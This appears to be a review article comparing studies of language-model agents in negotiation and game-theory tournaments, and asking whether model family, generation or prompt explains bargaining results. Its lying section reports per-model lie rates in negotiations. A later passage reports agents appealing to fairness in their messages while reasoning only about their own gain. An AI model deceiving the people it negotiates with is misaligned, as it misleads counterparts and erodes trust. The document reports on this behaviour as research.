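Making one party greedy or hostile lowered GPT-4's success rate but raised GPT-4o mini's. GPT-4's rate fell from 81% to 57% when one of the six parties was greedy, and to 63% when one tried to sabotage the deal. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 55% to 80% with a greedy party and to 90% with a saboteur. García and colleagues also found that GPT-4o mini did better with a saboteur, succeeding 90% of the time compared with 70% without one. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other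 parties may make concessions earlier when one party is difficult.

They nevertheless count the original finding as confirmed, but only part of it was. Greedy agents did keep more for themselves, and the targets of sabotage did worse. The original study also found that such behaviour harms the group, but this did not hold for GPT-4o mini when only one ordinary party misbehaved.

Willis and colleagues had models criticise and rewrite their own strategies, and warned that this makes aggression more viable. The table shows how often aggressive players took over before and after the rewriting, first in populations with equal numbers of each attitude and then in populations where eight of the twelve players started aggressive.

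| Model | Equal start | Aggressive majority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% → 19% | 66% → 49% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% → 4% | 22% → 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% → 16% | 36% → 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 23% | 12% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% → 21% | 24% → 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% → 27% | 36% → 62% |

The warning held for all four Claude and Gemini models. For the two OpenAI models, the effect was small or reversed in both generations. This is the strongest hint in any of the reruns that the method's effect depends on model family, but it is based on only two models per developer.

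Noise had a more consistent effect. When every move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite, aggressive players took over more often in all 18 combinations of model and prompt, provided that the three attitudes started out equal. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise helps aggressive players because opponents can no longer be sure that a defection was deliberate. This explanation would apply to strategies from any developer.

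The best-known effect of telling a model how to behave in NegotiationArena has been studied less. Bianchi and colleagues told GPT-4 to act desperate and beg, which improved its payoffs by 20% against an ordinary GPT-4. Telling it to be cunning and insulting made it win more often in the ultimatum game, but its average payoff stayed about the same because more negotiations failed. Ríos and colleagues did not repeat these tests on newer models.

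### Explanations: why the results came out as they did

Abdelnabi and colleagues took success in their games as a sign of skill in communication and negotiation. García and colleagues tested this by removing the negotiation. The model playing the company that makes the final proposal got the public description of the game and time to think, then had to propose a deal without hearing from the other parties. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 90% of these solo games, compared with 80% when it negotiated with the other parties. Qwen 2.5 32B also found an acceptable deal on its own.

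Solo play works because the other parties' preferences are easy to guess from the description. A party called the Environmental League, for example, will want the option that protects wildlife. The software also accepts a deal for the other parties whenever it meets their minimum, so they have no real vote.

However, this result also depended on the prompt. When the prompt included all the reasoning steps, GPT-4o mini succeeded in only 30% of solo games, compared with 70% of games with discussion, while Qwen 2.5 32B succeeded every time with or without discussion. The benchmark may therefore sometimes measure negotiation, but a high score doesn't prove that a model can negotiate. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also report that a simple rule, with no language model, succeeded in 63% of basic games. Under this rule, each party in turn adjusts the deal until the deal meets that party's minimum.

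Neither NegotiationArena study shows that *anchoring* causes the link between opening and final prices, although both interpret it that way. Anchoring is a human bias in which the first number someone hears pulls their judgement towards it. In the original test, a seller with higher costs might both open higher and hold out for more, which would produce a correlation without any bias.

The rerun's price conversion can also create a correlation between opening and final prices by itself. Ríos and colleagues converted each price into the share of the surplus that it would give the seller. Suppose a seller always opens at 50 and settles at 45. If the seller's limit is 20 and the buyer's is 80, the converted prices are 0.50 and 0.42. If the seller's limit is 40 instead, they are 0.25 and 0.13. Both fall although neither actual price changed. This is a concern because the models tended to open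 at round numbers such as 50 whatever their costs were. A better test would have the software pick the opening price at random.

Willis and colleagues suggest that models favour cooperation because developers train them to follow human values, and Zúñiga Bolívar agrees, but neither study compared a model before and after such training. The game's payoffs may explain the cooperation instead, since two players who keep cooperating earn three times as much as two who keep defecting. Strategies that return cooperation would then do well no matter who wrote them.

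Two models can produce similar results even when their strategies behave differently, as the two Claude models did. Zúñiga Bolívar takes their almost identical results under the plain prompt, with aggressive takeovers in 4% and 2% of simulations, as a sign that Anthropic's models have a stable disposition. But the aggressive strategies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated more with each other (21% of moves) than with cooperative opponents (15%), while those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 never cooperated with each other but did so in 30% of moves against cooperative opponents. When aggressive players started in the majority, the two models' results were no longer similar, at 36% and 12%.

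### Why a failed rerun is hard to read

Reruns on another developer's model usually changed the model family, the generation and the software together. When a finding fails in such a rerun, any of the three could be responsible, so the failure alone doesn't show that the finding was specific to the first family.

NegotiationArena found that buyers had an advantage, while Ríos and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured sellers. If they had tested only Gemini 2.5 Pro, the reversal would have looked like a difference between Google's models and the GPT and Claude models in the original study. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 belongs to the same family as Claude 2, which was in the original study, so a change of generation could explain the reversal without any difference between families.

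A model's generation can also change the effect of a study's method. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven et al., 2025) reran a study of agents that share a limited resource. Older models benefited a lot from having the limits spelled out, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implied. Someone who compared an old model from one developer with a new model from another could easily mistake this difference for a family effect.

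Differences in capability tier can also confound the comparison. Zúñiga Bolívar treats GPT-5.4 Mini as the successor to GPT-4o, although it is a small model and GPT-4o was a flagship. With an aggressive majority at the start, aggressive takeovers under the plain prompt fell from 66% with GPT-4o to 22% with GPT-5.4 Mini. The software also changed. In the original study, GPT-4o turned every strategy into code, whereas in the new one each developer's model coded its own strategies. A family whose models make more coding mistakes could therefore appear to have a different tendency to cooperate.

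Results for Llama 2 13B and Mixtral give a rough idea of how much software and chance can affect scores. When Carrasco Pollo and colleagues repeated Scoreable Games with these same models, the scores fell by 27 and 35 points, even before anyone repaired the code. They had also stored the models' internal numbers at lower precision to fit the models on the available hardware. So if another developer's model scores 20 points below a published result, that is weak evidence of a difference between families.

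A successful rerun is easier to interpret than a failed one. The effect of noise in the prisoner's dilemma appeared again with new model families, new generations and different code, so it probably does not depend much on any of them.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites the trouble with Scoreable Games as a reason for running its experiment on two models. Testing two models helps with comparisons within a study, but comparing the results with older work also requires running at least one of the older models in the new set-up. Zúñiga Bolívar considered adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 copes better with noise, but decided against it because choosing an extra test after seeing the results could bias the analysis. Including the older model from the start would have avoided that problem.

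## How bargaining behaviour differs between families in tournaments

In a tournament, all the models play with the same prompts, software and scoring, so differences between them should come from the models themselves or from chance. Several groups have run tournaments with models from three or more developers. Individual models differ widely, but the ranking of developers changes from game to game, and two models from the same developer often differ more than models from competing developers.

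### Thirteen models in three business-school exercises

For PieArena, Zhu and colleagues started with 326 chat models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, and removed those that could not negotiate sensibly with a copy of themselves. In one test, a buyer wants complete freedom over how to use a site, but the seller will sell only if the site's current use continues, so no price can satisfy both. A model had to walk away every time. In another test, it had to agree on a job offer that left neither side worse off than having no deal. The researchers also removed near-duplicates and added some newer models, ending with 13.

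This screening excludes models that would lose for trivial reasons, but it also means the tournament provides little evidence about each family's less competent negotiators.

Each model negotiated with each of the other 12 six times in each role, in three exercises. In the first, a recruiter and a candidate settle the terms of a job. In the second, an inventor licenses an invention to a firm for an upfront payment and a bonus if a regulator approves it, and the two sides disagree about how likely approval is. In the third, a homeowner and a contractor haggle over a price.

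To rank the models, Zhu and colleagues gave each one a skill rating, θ, and estimated all the ratings together. Model A's expected share of the surplus against model B is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* = θ(A) − θ(B) + order + role

The "order" term adjusts for who speaks first, and the "role" term adjusts for which side has the easier position. Ratings are relative to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is rated 0. GPT-5's rating for price haggling was 0.46, so it should take 61% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 was rated −0.55, so GPT-5 should take 73% against it.

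Adjusting for role and speaking order matters. In price haggling, the better role was worth 0.48, enough to give one of two equal models 62% of the surplus. The role advantage was about as large as GPT-5's advantage over Gemini 2.5 Flash. Speaking first slightly reduced an equal model's share, to about 46%.

The table shows the rankings with a plain prompt, without the planning add-on that Zhu and colleagues also tested.

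| Developer | Model | Job offer | Licence | Price only | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 8 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| OpenAI | o4-mini-high | 13 | 13 | 8 | 12 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 3 Mini | 12 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
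| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Baidu | ERNIE 4.5 | 7 | 12 | 13 | 13 |

The developer explains little of the difference in models' ratings. The average ratings of the OpenAI, xAI and Google models are within 0.02 of each other, which is worth less than half a percentage point of the surplus. The gap between two models from the same developer can be much larger. GPT-5, for example, is expected to take 62% of the surplus when it bargains with o4-mini-high, another OpenAI model. Many of the differences in rank are also too small to be reliable, since the margins of error of the models ranked third to ninth overlap.

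The Claude models are the best candidates for a family effect, but only in price haggling. Both ranked near the bottom there, and with the planning add-on they placed 11th and 12th. Both did well in the job-offer exercise, where they clearly beat Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had clearly beaten them on price. Results from either game alone would therefore give a misleading picture of how well Claude bargains. These are also only two models of the same generation, and other Claude models may not share the pattern.

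### Lying, arithmetic and bad deals

Zhu and colleagues also had language models judge how often each negotiator lied, without telling them which model they were reading. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest reported rate, at 39.9%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 33.9%, GPT-4.1 at 32.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 31.7%, Claude Opus 4.5 at 26.8% and GPT-5 at 22.6%. The Grok models all had lower rates, with Grok 4.1 Fast at 18.2%, Grok 3 at 16.1% and Grok 4 at 11.3%.

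The low rates for Grok look more like a family trait than anything in the rankings does, because they hold for four models of different generations and sizes. However, the margins of error for Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 overlap, so Grok is not completely separate from other families.

The game had a large effect on lying too. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23.3% in the two exercises with several terms and 50.4% in price haggling. For o4-mini-high, the rates were 6.4% and 46.8%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over a single price leaves little to argue with except claims nobody can check, such as a rival quote or an urgent deadline. The planning add-on raised GPT-4.1's lie rate to 45.7% and lowered Claude Opus 4.5's to 19.1%. Lie rates therefore depend on the game and the prompt as well as the model.

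In the exercises with several terms, a lie rate ten percentage points above the opponent's was associated with only about 0.3 points more of the surplus. Lying may not have caused this gain, because models that lie more may also bargain harder in other ways.

In the same exercises, models had to calculate what a contract was worth to them, and their accuracy varied more between generations than between developers. GPT-5.2 was right every time and GPT-5 almost every time, but GPT-4.1 was right only 5.4% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro was right 94.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12.0%, and the Grok models improved similarly between generations.

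Good arithmetic did not guarantee good bargaining. In the two exercises that required calculation, o4-mini-high had 95.8% accuracy but came last in both. Grok 3 had 15.3% accuracy but came third when Zhu and colleagues pooled the results of the two exercises.

Most models almost never accepted a deal that was worse than walking away. The four exceptions were ERNIE 4.5, which avoided such deals in 95.0% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash (97.5%), GPT-4.1 (97.8%) and Grok 3 (98.0%). They come from four different developers, but all scored below 50% on arithmetic, so some of their bad deals may have been miscalculations. These figures understate how common bad deals are among language models generally, because the screening had already removed the models most likely to accept them.

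### Five models haggling over the same goods

Bergemann and colleagues tested fewer models but logged every offer, so we can see how each model got its result. The seller always names the first price, and the two sides have up to ten rounds to agree. The table covers the 400 items on which a deal could benefit both sides. Each figure is a model's average over all five opponents, including a copy of itself.

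| Model | Surplus share as buyer | Surplus share as seller | Deal rate as buyer | Deal rate as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 47.2% | 77.0% | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 44.9% | 72.6% | 96.7% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 34.1% | 57.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 35.1% | 49.6% | about 94% | about 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 24.3% | 57.6% | 86.4% | 94.9% |

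Again, models from the same developer differed more than the developers' averages did. Averaged over both roles, o3 took 16 points more than GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro took 18 points more than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The averages for OpenAI and Google were 4 points apart.

The most distinctive behaviour was o3's opening price. As a seller, it started at 3.04 times its cost on average, while the other four started at 1.97 to 2.14 times. It then gave up 55% of its remaining margin per round, faster than any other seller, but its high opening more than made up for these concessions. On an item that cost $100, o3 would open at $304 and drop to about $192 in the next round. A seller that opened at $214 and conceded at Gemini 2.5 Pro's slower rate of 43% would drop to about $165.

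As a buyer, o3 did the reverse and conceded more slowly than any other model, closing 47% of the distance to its limit per round. Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 67%, the most of any buyer, and its negotiations averaged only 5.7 rounds. It had the smallest share and the lowest deal rate.

Bergemann and colleagues conclude that an aggressive opening, measured concessions and patience are associated with both more surplus and more deals. Their results support this better for buyers than for sellers. The five buyers rank in the same order by surplus share and by deal rate. Among sellers, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-highest surplus share but the lowest deal rate.

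A high opening also can't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro did so well as a seller. It took 73% of the surplus, while three models that opened at about the same level took 50% to 58%. The evidence that high openings help therefore comes mostly from o3. With only five models to compare, we can't rule out that o3 succeeded because of something else it does better.

Every model's prompt included advice to open aggressively, use precise numbers and make smaller and smaller concessions. Some of the difference between o3 and the other models may also reflect how closely each model followed this advice, and a prompt without it might produce a different ranking.

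Aggressive bargaining by o3 also led some opponents to sell at a loss. On the 200 items where no deal could benefit both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss 11.5% of the time, even though both models come from the same developer. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and o3 itself mostly avoided such sales.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game

The strongest claim that developers' models have recognisable styles comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game without haggling. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports seven tournaments of this game. The models played against each other and against ten classic strategies, such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. They chose each move during play, whereas Willis and colleagues had models write complete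 strategies in advance. After each phase, successful strategies received more copies and unsuccessful ones could die out.

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Google's models as ruthless, because they exploited cooperative opponents and punished those that defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results. Claude was the quickest to resume cooperation after an opponent had exploited it. Payne and Alloui-Cros call these styles "strategic fingerprints".

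The models were small and are now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash, and Claude 3 Haiku. For OpenAI and Google, two generations behaved in similar ways, which is some evidence of a family style. The evidence for Claude's style comes from one model in one tournament. The researchers ran each of their four main conditions only once. The nearly 32,000 moves give a fair picture of how the models played, but different strategies could easily survive in a second run.

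The ultimatum game also removes repetition, because one player makes a single offer and the other accepts or rejects it. People usually offer slightly more than 40% of the sum. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models for an offer and for the smallest share they would accept. The study varied the sum from $10 to $10,000 and whether each player was a human or an AI, and repeated every combination 50 times.

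| Model | Average offer | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (DeepSeek) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral) | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 67.9% | 36.3% |

"Tough" is too simple a label for GPT-5 mini, which made the stingiest offers but would accept almost any offer, however small. This is the standard game-theory strategy for a player who cares only about money. Araujo and Uhlig assume that people reject offers below 25%. On that assumption, GPT-5 mini's stinginess lost it about 60% of what it could have earned when it played against a human on its own behalf.

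Within each model, offers also varied by more than most of the gaps between the models' averages. When Llama 3.3 70B played for itself against another AI, it offered about 92% of $10. When it advised a person playing against an AI, it suggested offering about 7%. The DeepSeek model offered another AI about 54% of $10 but only about 6% of $10,000. A different mix of sums and players would therefore have produced a different ranking.

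The choice of models limits what this study can show about developers. Five of the six are open models that ran on a laptop, and they vary greatly in size. One of them is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further, as its name indicates, so it could count in either family.

### Do the same families come out tough each time?

OpenAI's and Google's models change character from study to study. Anthropic's look fairly soft in two games and strong in a third.

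| Developer | Price haggling in PieArena | Price haggling in Bergemann et al. | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | First to eighth of 13 | o3 first of five in both roles, GPT-4.1 third or fourth | Trusting, even at a high cost | Lowest offers |
| Google | Sixth and seventh | Gemini 2.5 Pro second, Gemini 2.5 Flash the weakest buyer | Ruthless | Gemma made low offers |
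| Anthropic | Eleventh and twelfth | Not tested | Most forgiving | Not tested |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the games. The best evidence is PieArena, in which the same 13 models faced the same opponents in three exercises. The rank correlation between the job-offer and price results is about −0.1, so a model's rank in one does not predict its rank in the other. The licence results have a rank correlation of only about 0.2 with each of these. If rankings change this much within one tournament, there is no reason to expect them to agree between price haggling and the prisoner's dilemma.

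Gemini 2.5 Flash played in three of the studies, so differences between its results cannot come from the model version. Payne and Alloui-Cros found it ruthless, Bergemann and colleagues found that it gave in faster than any other buyer, and it was average at price haggling in PieArena. A preference for quick gains might explain the first two results, since it could make a model exploit a cooperative partner and also accept the first tolerable price. One of the Gemini models in the prisoner's dilemma justified defecting by the need to score points in the short term, since the game might end at any moment.

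For OpenAI, the model version may matter more. The trusting models in the prisoner's dilemma were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, while the hard bargainers in the other studies were o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. OpenAI's newer models may be tougher, but nobody ran the old and new models in the same game, so the difference could also come from the games.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are the only models that haggled over prices in both PieArena and the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues. They performed almost equally in PieArena, while in the other tournament GPT-4.1's average share over both roles was 46% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 41%. The two studies are therefore compatible on the one comparison they share, even though their rules and prompts differed.

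The opponents can also change a ranking. As a seller, o3 took 88% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but 68% from a copy of itself, so its average depends on which other models are in the tournament. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues address this problem by treating the choice of agent as a game itself, which they call a meta-game. They had agents divide items that each side valued differently, estimated the meta-game from the results and looked for its equilibria. An equilibrium is a mix of agents in which no player could do better by switching agents.

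Suppose a tough agent gets 70 points against a soft one, which gets 30. Two soft agents get 50 each, and two tough agents get only 20 each because they often fail to agree. The tough agent scores higher on average when fewer than two-thirds of the opponents are tough, and the soft agent scores higher when more than two-thirds are. They score equally at two-thirds, and that mix is the equilibrium. An ordinary league table shows only the result for the mix of agents the organisers invited.

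Families may also differ in how they respond to tough opponents. A family that concedes easily to them would rank lower in a tournament with many tough agents than in one with few, even if its behaviour stayed the same.

General capability also explains some differences that might look like family effects. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* compared more than 30 models over more than 5,000 games in which agents divided items, negotiated treaties or decided how to spend a shared budget. It measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. More capable models created more value together and took more from weaker opponents. The effect of a capability gap was more consistent in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably help.

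The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models bargain better. In Bergemann and colleagues' study, the more expensive Gemini model easily beat the cheaper one. In PieArena, however, GPT-5 ranked above the newer GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.5 was near the bottom in price haggling. Payne and Alloui-Cros roughly matched their models by capability tier across developers, but neither Bergemann and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues did. PieArena included four OpenAI models, two of them small or from an earlier generation, but only two Claude models. Even a comparison of family averages therefore partly reflects which models the researchers chose.

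## An experiment that varied developer, capability and prompt

Liang and Xu, of the University of Connecticut, ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. Their set of models was more balanced than the tournaments', with a flagship, a mid-tier and a baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. They also varied the prompts, which let them test whether the same prompt change affects each developer's models in the same way.

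### The supply contract

A retailer wants to buy a product from a supplier. Each unit costs the supplier $30 to make, and the retailer sells it for $60. Demand is either high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The retailer knows which, while the supplier knows only that the two are equally likely. They negotiate a quantity *q* and a total payment *T*:

buyer's profit = 60 × expected sales − *T*

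seller's profit = *T* − 30*q*

The best quantity is 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. An extra unit costs half its retail price to make, so it is worth making only if it has at least an even chance of selling. With high demand, the buyer, a retailer, can expect to sell about 76 of 80 units, because demand sometimes falls short. Those sales bring in $4,561, which leaves a surplus of $2,161 to divide after production costs of $2,400. If the buyer pays the seller $3,400, the seller makes $1,000 and the buyer makes $1,161, or 54% of the surplus. With low demand, the surplus is only $961.

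The two sides take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Each side also has a *discount factor*, a number below 1 that multiplies its profit once for every round after the first. A profit of $1,000 agreed in round 3 is worth $810 to a patient side with a factor of 0.9, but $160 to an impatient side with a factor of 0.4. Both sides know both factors.

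An impatient side is in a weak position, because a small share now may be worth more to it than a large share later. If both sides knew the demand and the buyer made the first offer, standard bargaining theory would give

buyer's share = (1 − *δ*ₛ) / (1 − *δ*ᵦ*δ*ₛ)

where *δ*ᵦ is the buyer's discount factor and *δ*ₛ the seller's. A buyer with a factor of 0.9 facing a seller with 0.4 should get 94% of the surplus. With the factors reversed, the buyer should get 16%.

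Private information complicates this because a buyer with high demand has a reason to pretend that demand is low, since the seller might then settle for less. *Dynamic Bargaining in a Supply Chain with Asymmetric Demand Information* (Feng, Lai and Lu, 2015) works out the equilibrium of this game. In equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy, and the seller draws the right conclusions from the buyer's offers. This solution applies when the seller opens, and Liang and Xu derived one for when the buyer opens.

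Perfectly rational players would agree in 1.25 rounds on average. When the buyer opens, they would settle in the first round. When the seller opens, a high-demand buyer would accept at once, while a low-demand buyer would reject the offer and make a counteroffer that the seller accepts.

### The design

Liang and Xu varied three features of the game: whether demand was high or low, which side opened, and how patient each side was. Patience had four settings. Both sides could have a factor of 0.9, the buyer's could fall to 0.7 or 0.4, or the seller's could fall to 0.4. This 2 × 2 × 4 design gives 16 conditions, and each model or pairing played each condition 15 times. The main analysis has three blocks:

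- *Self-play.* All nine models took part, for 2,160 negotiations.
- *Flagships of different developers.* GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max negotiated with each other in both roles, for 1,440 negotiations.
- *Two tiers of one family.* GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini negotiated with each other in both roles, for 480 negotiations.

The other 5,760 negotiations tested variations such as removing the agents' messages, leaving discounting out of the prompts, or telling the seller that high demand was more likely.

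The table gives the self-play results. Efficiency is the surplus the two sides created, as a percentage of the maximum, with failed negotiations counted as zero. In the numbers-only version, agents could make, accept and reject offers but not write messages.

| Developer | Model | Tier | Efficiency | Irrational deals | Buyer's share | Buyer's share, numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | Flagship | 98.2% | 0% | 37.9% | 40.5% |
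| OpenAI | GPT-5-mini | Mid-tier | 94.0% | 0% | 41.9% | 51.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini | Baseline | 84.6% | 36.2% | 39.8% | 64.1% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | Flagship | 99.8% | 0% | 53.9% | 50.2% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | Mid-tier | 99.1% | 0% | 51.4% | 45.9% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Baseline | 98.7% | 2.9% | 44.3% | 41.7% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | Flagship | 98.7% | 0% | 91.4% | 91.0% |
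| Alibaba | Qwen3-32B | Mid-tier | 96.1% | 1.7% | 66.8% | 60.2% |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-14B | Baseline | 89.8% | 20.0% | 52.7% | 50.0% |

### What held for all three developers

Almost every negotiation ended in a deal, whichever company made the model. Only 24 of the 2,160 self-play negotiations failed, and 22 of those were between copies of GPT-4o-mini.

Every model also took longer to agree than theory predicts. Negotiations averaged 2.98 rounds overall, ranging from 2.43 for GPT-5-mini to 3.75 for Qwen3-Max. Sellers who made the first offer proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between the two best quantities, instead of making an offer designed to separate the two kinds of buyer. Those offers can't fully explain the delay, because negotiations took just as long when the buyer opened. Buyers usually proposed nearly the right quantity straight away, and the two sides then haggled over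 the price.

Efficiency rose with tier in all three families. The gain from baseline to flagship was 14 points at OpenAI, 9 at Alibaba and 1 at Google, whose baseline model was already as efficient as Alibaba's flagship. The direction of the tier effect is therefore consistent across these developers, but its size varies widely.

The ranking changes when efficiency is discounted for delay. Qwen3-Max falls from 98.7% to 50.8%, the lowest of the nine, because it took so many rounds. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a baseline model, scores 79.3%, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 76.9%. Since two models can exchange offers within seconds, Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test, not an estimate of what a firm would lose.

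On average, the models also split the surplus more evenly than theory predicts. When only the buyer was impatient, with a factor of 0.4, the equilibrium gives the buyer about 13%, but buyers got 40%. When only the seller was impatient, the equilibrium gives the buyer about 91%, but buyers got 71%.

Qwen3-Max fits poorly with Liang and Xu's report that all nine models drew outcomes towards an even split. Its buyers averaged 91% over the four patience settings, so they must have taken at least 65% in each, including the one where theory predicts 13%. All nine models did, however, respond less to patience than theory predicts.

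The rate of irrational deals was 19.2% for baseline models and 0% for flagships, but it varied greatly among the three baseline models. The two with high rates, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, are not reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a reasoning model, and its rate was only 2.9%.

The presence of reasoning explains the pattern at least as well as the idea that Google's training makes its agents unusually careful, which someone might infer from the baseline models alone. But the two models without reasoning are also the oldest, so the data can't separate reasoning from age. Size alone does not explain the pattern. In an extra test, the newer Qwen3-14B made irrational deals 5.4% of the time, compared with 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B, which has about the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

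The mistakes were simple. One buyer with low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units and said this would leave a small profit, although the expected revenue was $2,161. One seller offered 45 units for $900 and claimed this covered its costs, which were $1,350. Buyers made about four-fifths of these mistakes, probably because they had to estimate uncertain sales while sellers only had to multiply.

### Who gets the surplus

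The split between buyer and seller varied sharply by developer. In self-play, buyers took 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's.

These averages fit some families better than others. OpenAI's three models were within 4 points of each other and Google's within 10, but Alibaba's ranged from 53% to 91%. A firm that used the Alibaba average to predict the buyer's share would be wrong by 21 points for Qwen3-Max and 18 for Qwen2.5-14B. The gap between developers was also larger among the flagship models (54 points) than among the baseline models (13 points).

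Part of Alibaba's wide range may come from differences in its models' size and generation. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Max*, the flagship has more than 1 trillion parameters, over 30 times as many as Qwen3-32B. The baseline model is also from an earlier generation than the other two. With Qwen3-14B, which is from the same generation as those two, buyers took 63%, so the older baseline probably widened the range by about 10 points.

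The 40% for GPT-4o-mini deserves little weight because it includes irrational deals, where surplus shares mean little, and because it changed whenever the game changed. The buyer's share rose to 67% when Liang and Xu tripled the profit margin on each unit. GPT-5.2's average buyer's share was much steadier, staying between 36% and 42% when they raised the margin, removed messages, removed discounting, or changed the amount of reasoning.

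Removing messages raised the buyer's share for two OpenAI models and lowered it for two Google models. It rose by 9 points for GPT-5-mini and 24 for GPT-4o-mini, but fell by 5 or 6 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 4 for Gemini 3 Pro. The other five models, including one from OpenAI, one from Google and all of Alibaba's, showed no detectable change. This is an interaction between model family and messaging in which even the direction of the effect differs.

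When the messages are removed, Alibaba keeps its place in the order of the developers, but OpenAI's average rises to 52% and Google's falls to 46%, so those two change places. Liang and Xu nevertheless say that the order persists. It did persist when they kept the messages and left discounting out of the prompts, with averages of 40%, 49% and 73%.

The families also talked differently. A Claude model compared each agent's messages with its private reasoning and flagged turns where the agent appealed to fairness in its messages but reasoned only about its own gain. It flagged about 39% of turns by OpenAI's models, 51% to 59% by Alibaba's and 63% to 73% by Google's. No human checked these labels, so they are only a rough guide. Language can't be the only cause of the different splits, since Qwen3-Max's buyers took 91% with or without it.

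The effect of information about the buyer varied by developer. In a test with an impatient buyer and a patient seller, Liang and Xu raised the stated chance of high demand from 30% to 70%. A rational seller should then ask for more, because the buyer is more likely to be able to afford it. The buyer's share fell from 28% to 20% with OpenAI's models and from 31% to 19% with Google's, but only from 73% to 71% with Alibaba's.

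### Self-play and cross-play

As a buyer, Gemini 3 Pro took 66.7% of the surplus against the other two flagships but 54% against copies of itself, so self-play alone would make it look like an unremarkable bargainer. The table below, which gives the buyer's share in self-play and cross-play, shows why the two results differ.

| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
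| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

A self-play result combines how much a model wins as a buyer with how much it gives away as a seller. The split is close to even whether the model is good in both roles or poor in both, because its two copies are evenly matched.

Each column compares sellers facing the same buyer. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro gave away similar amounts, while Qwen3-Max gave away at least 23 points more than either. Each row compares buyers facing the same seller. Qwen3-Max took the most from every seller, followed by Gemini and then GPT-5.2. Qwen3-Max's 91% in self-play therefore comes from pairing a strong buyer with a seller that gives away a lot. A firm that chose Qwen3-Max as its buyer because of that figure would get only about 60% from the other developers' flagships. If it used Qwen3-Max as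 its seller against them, it would keep 27%.

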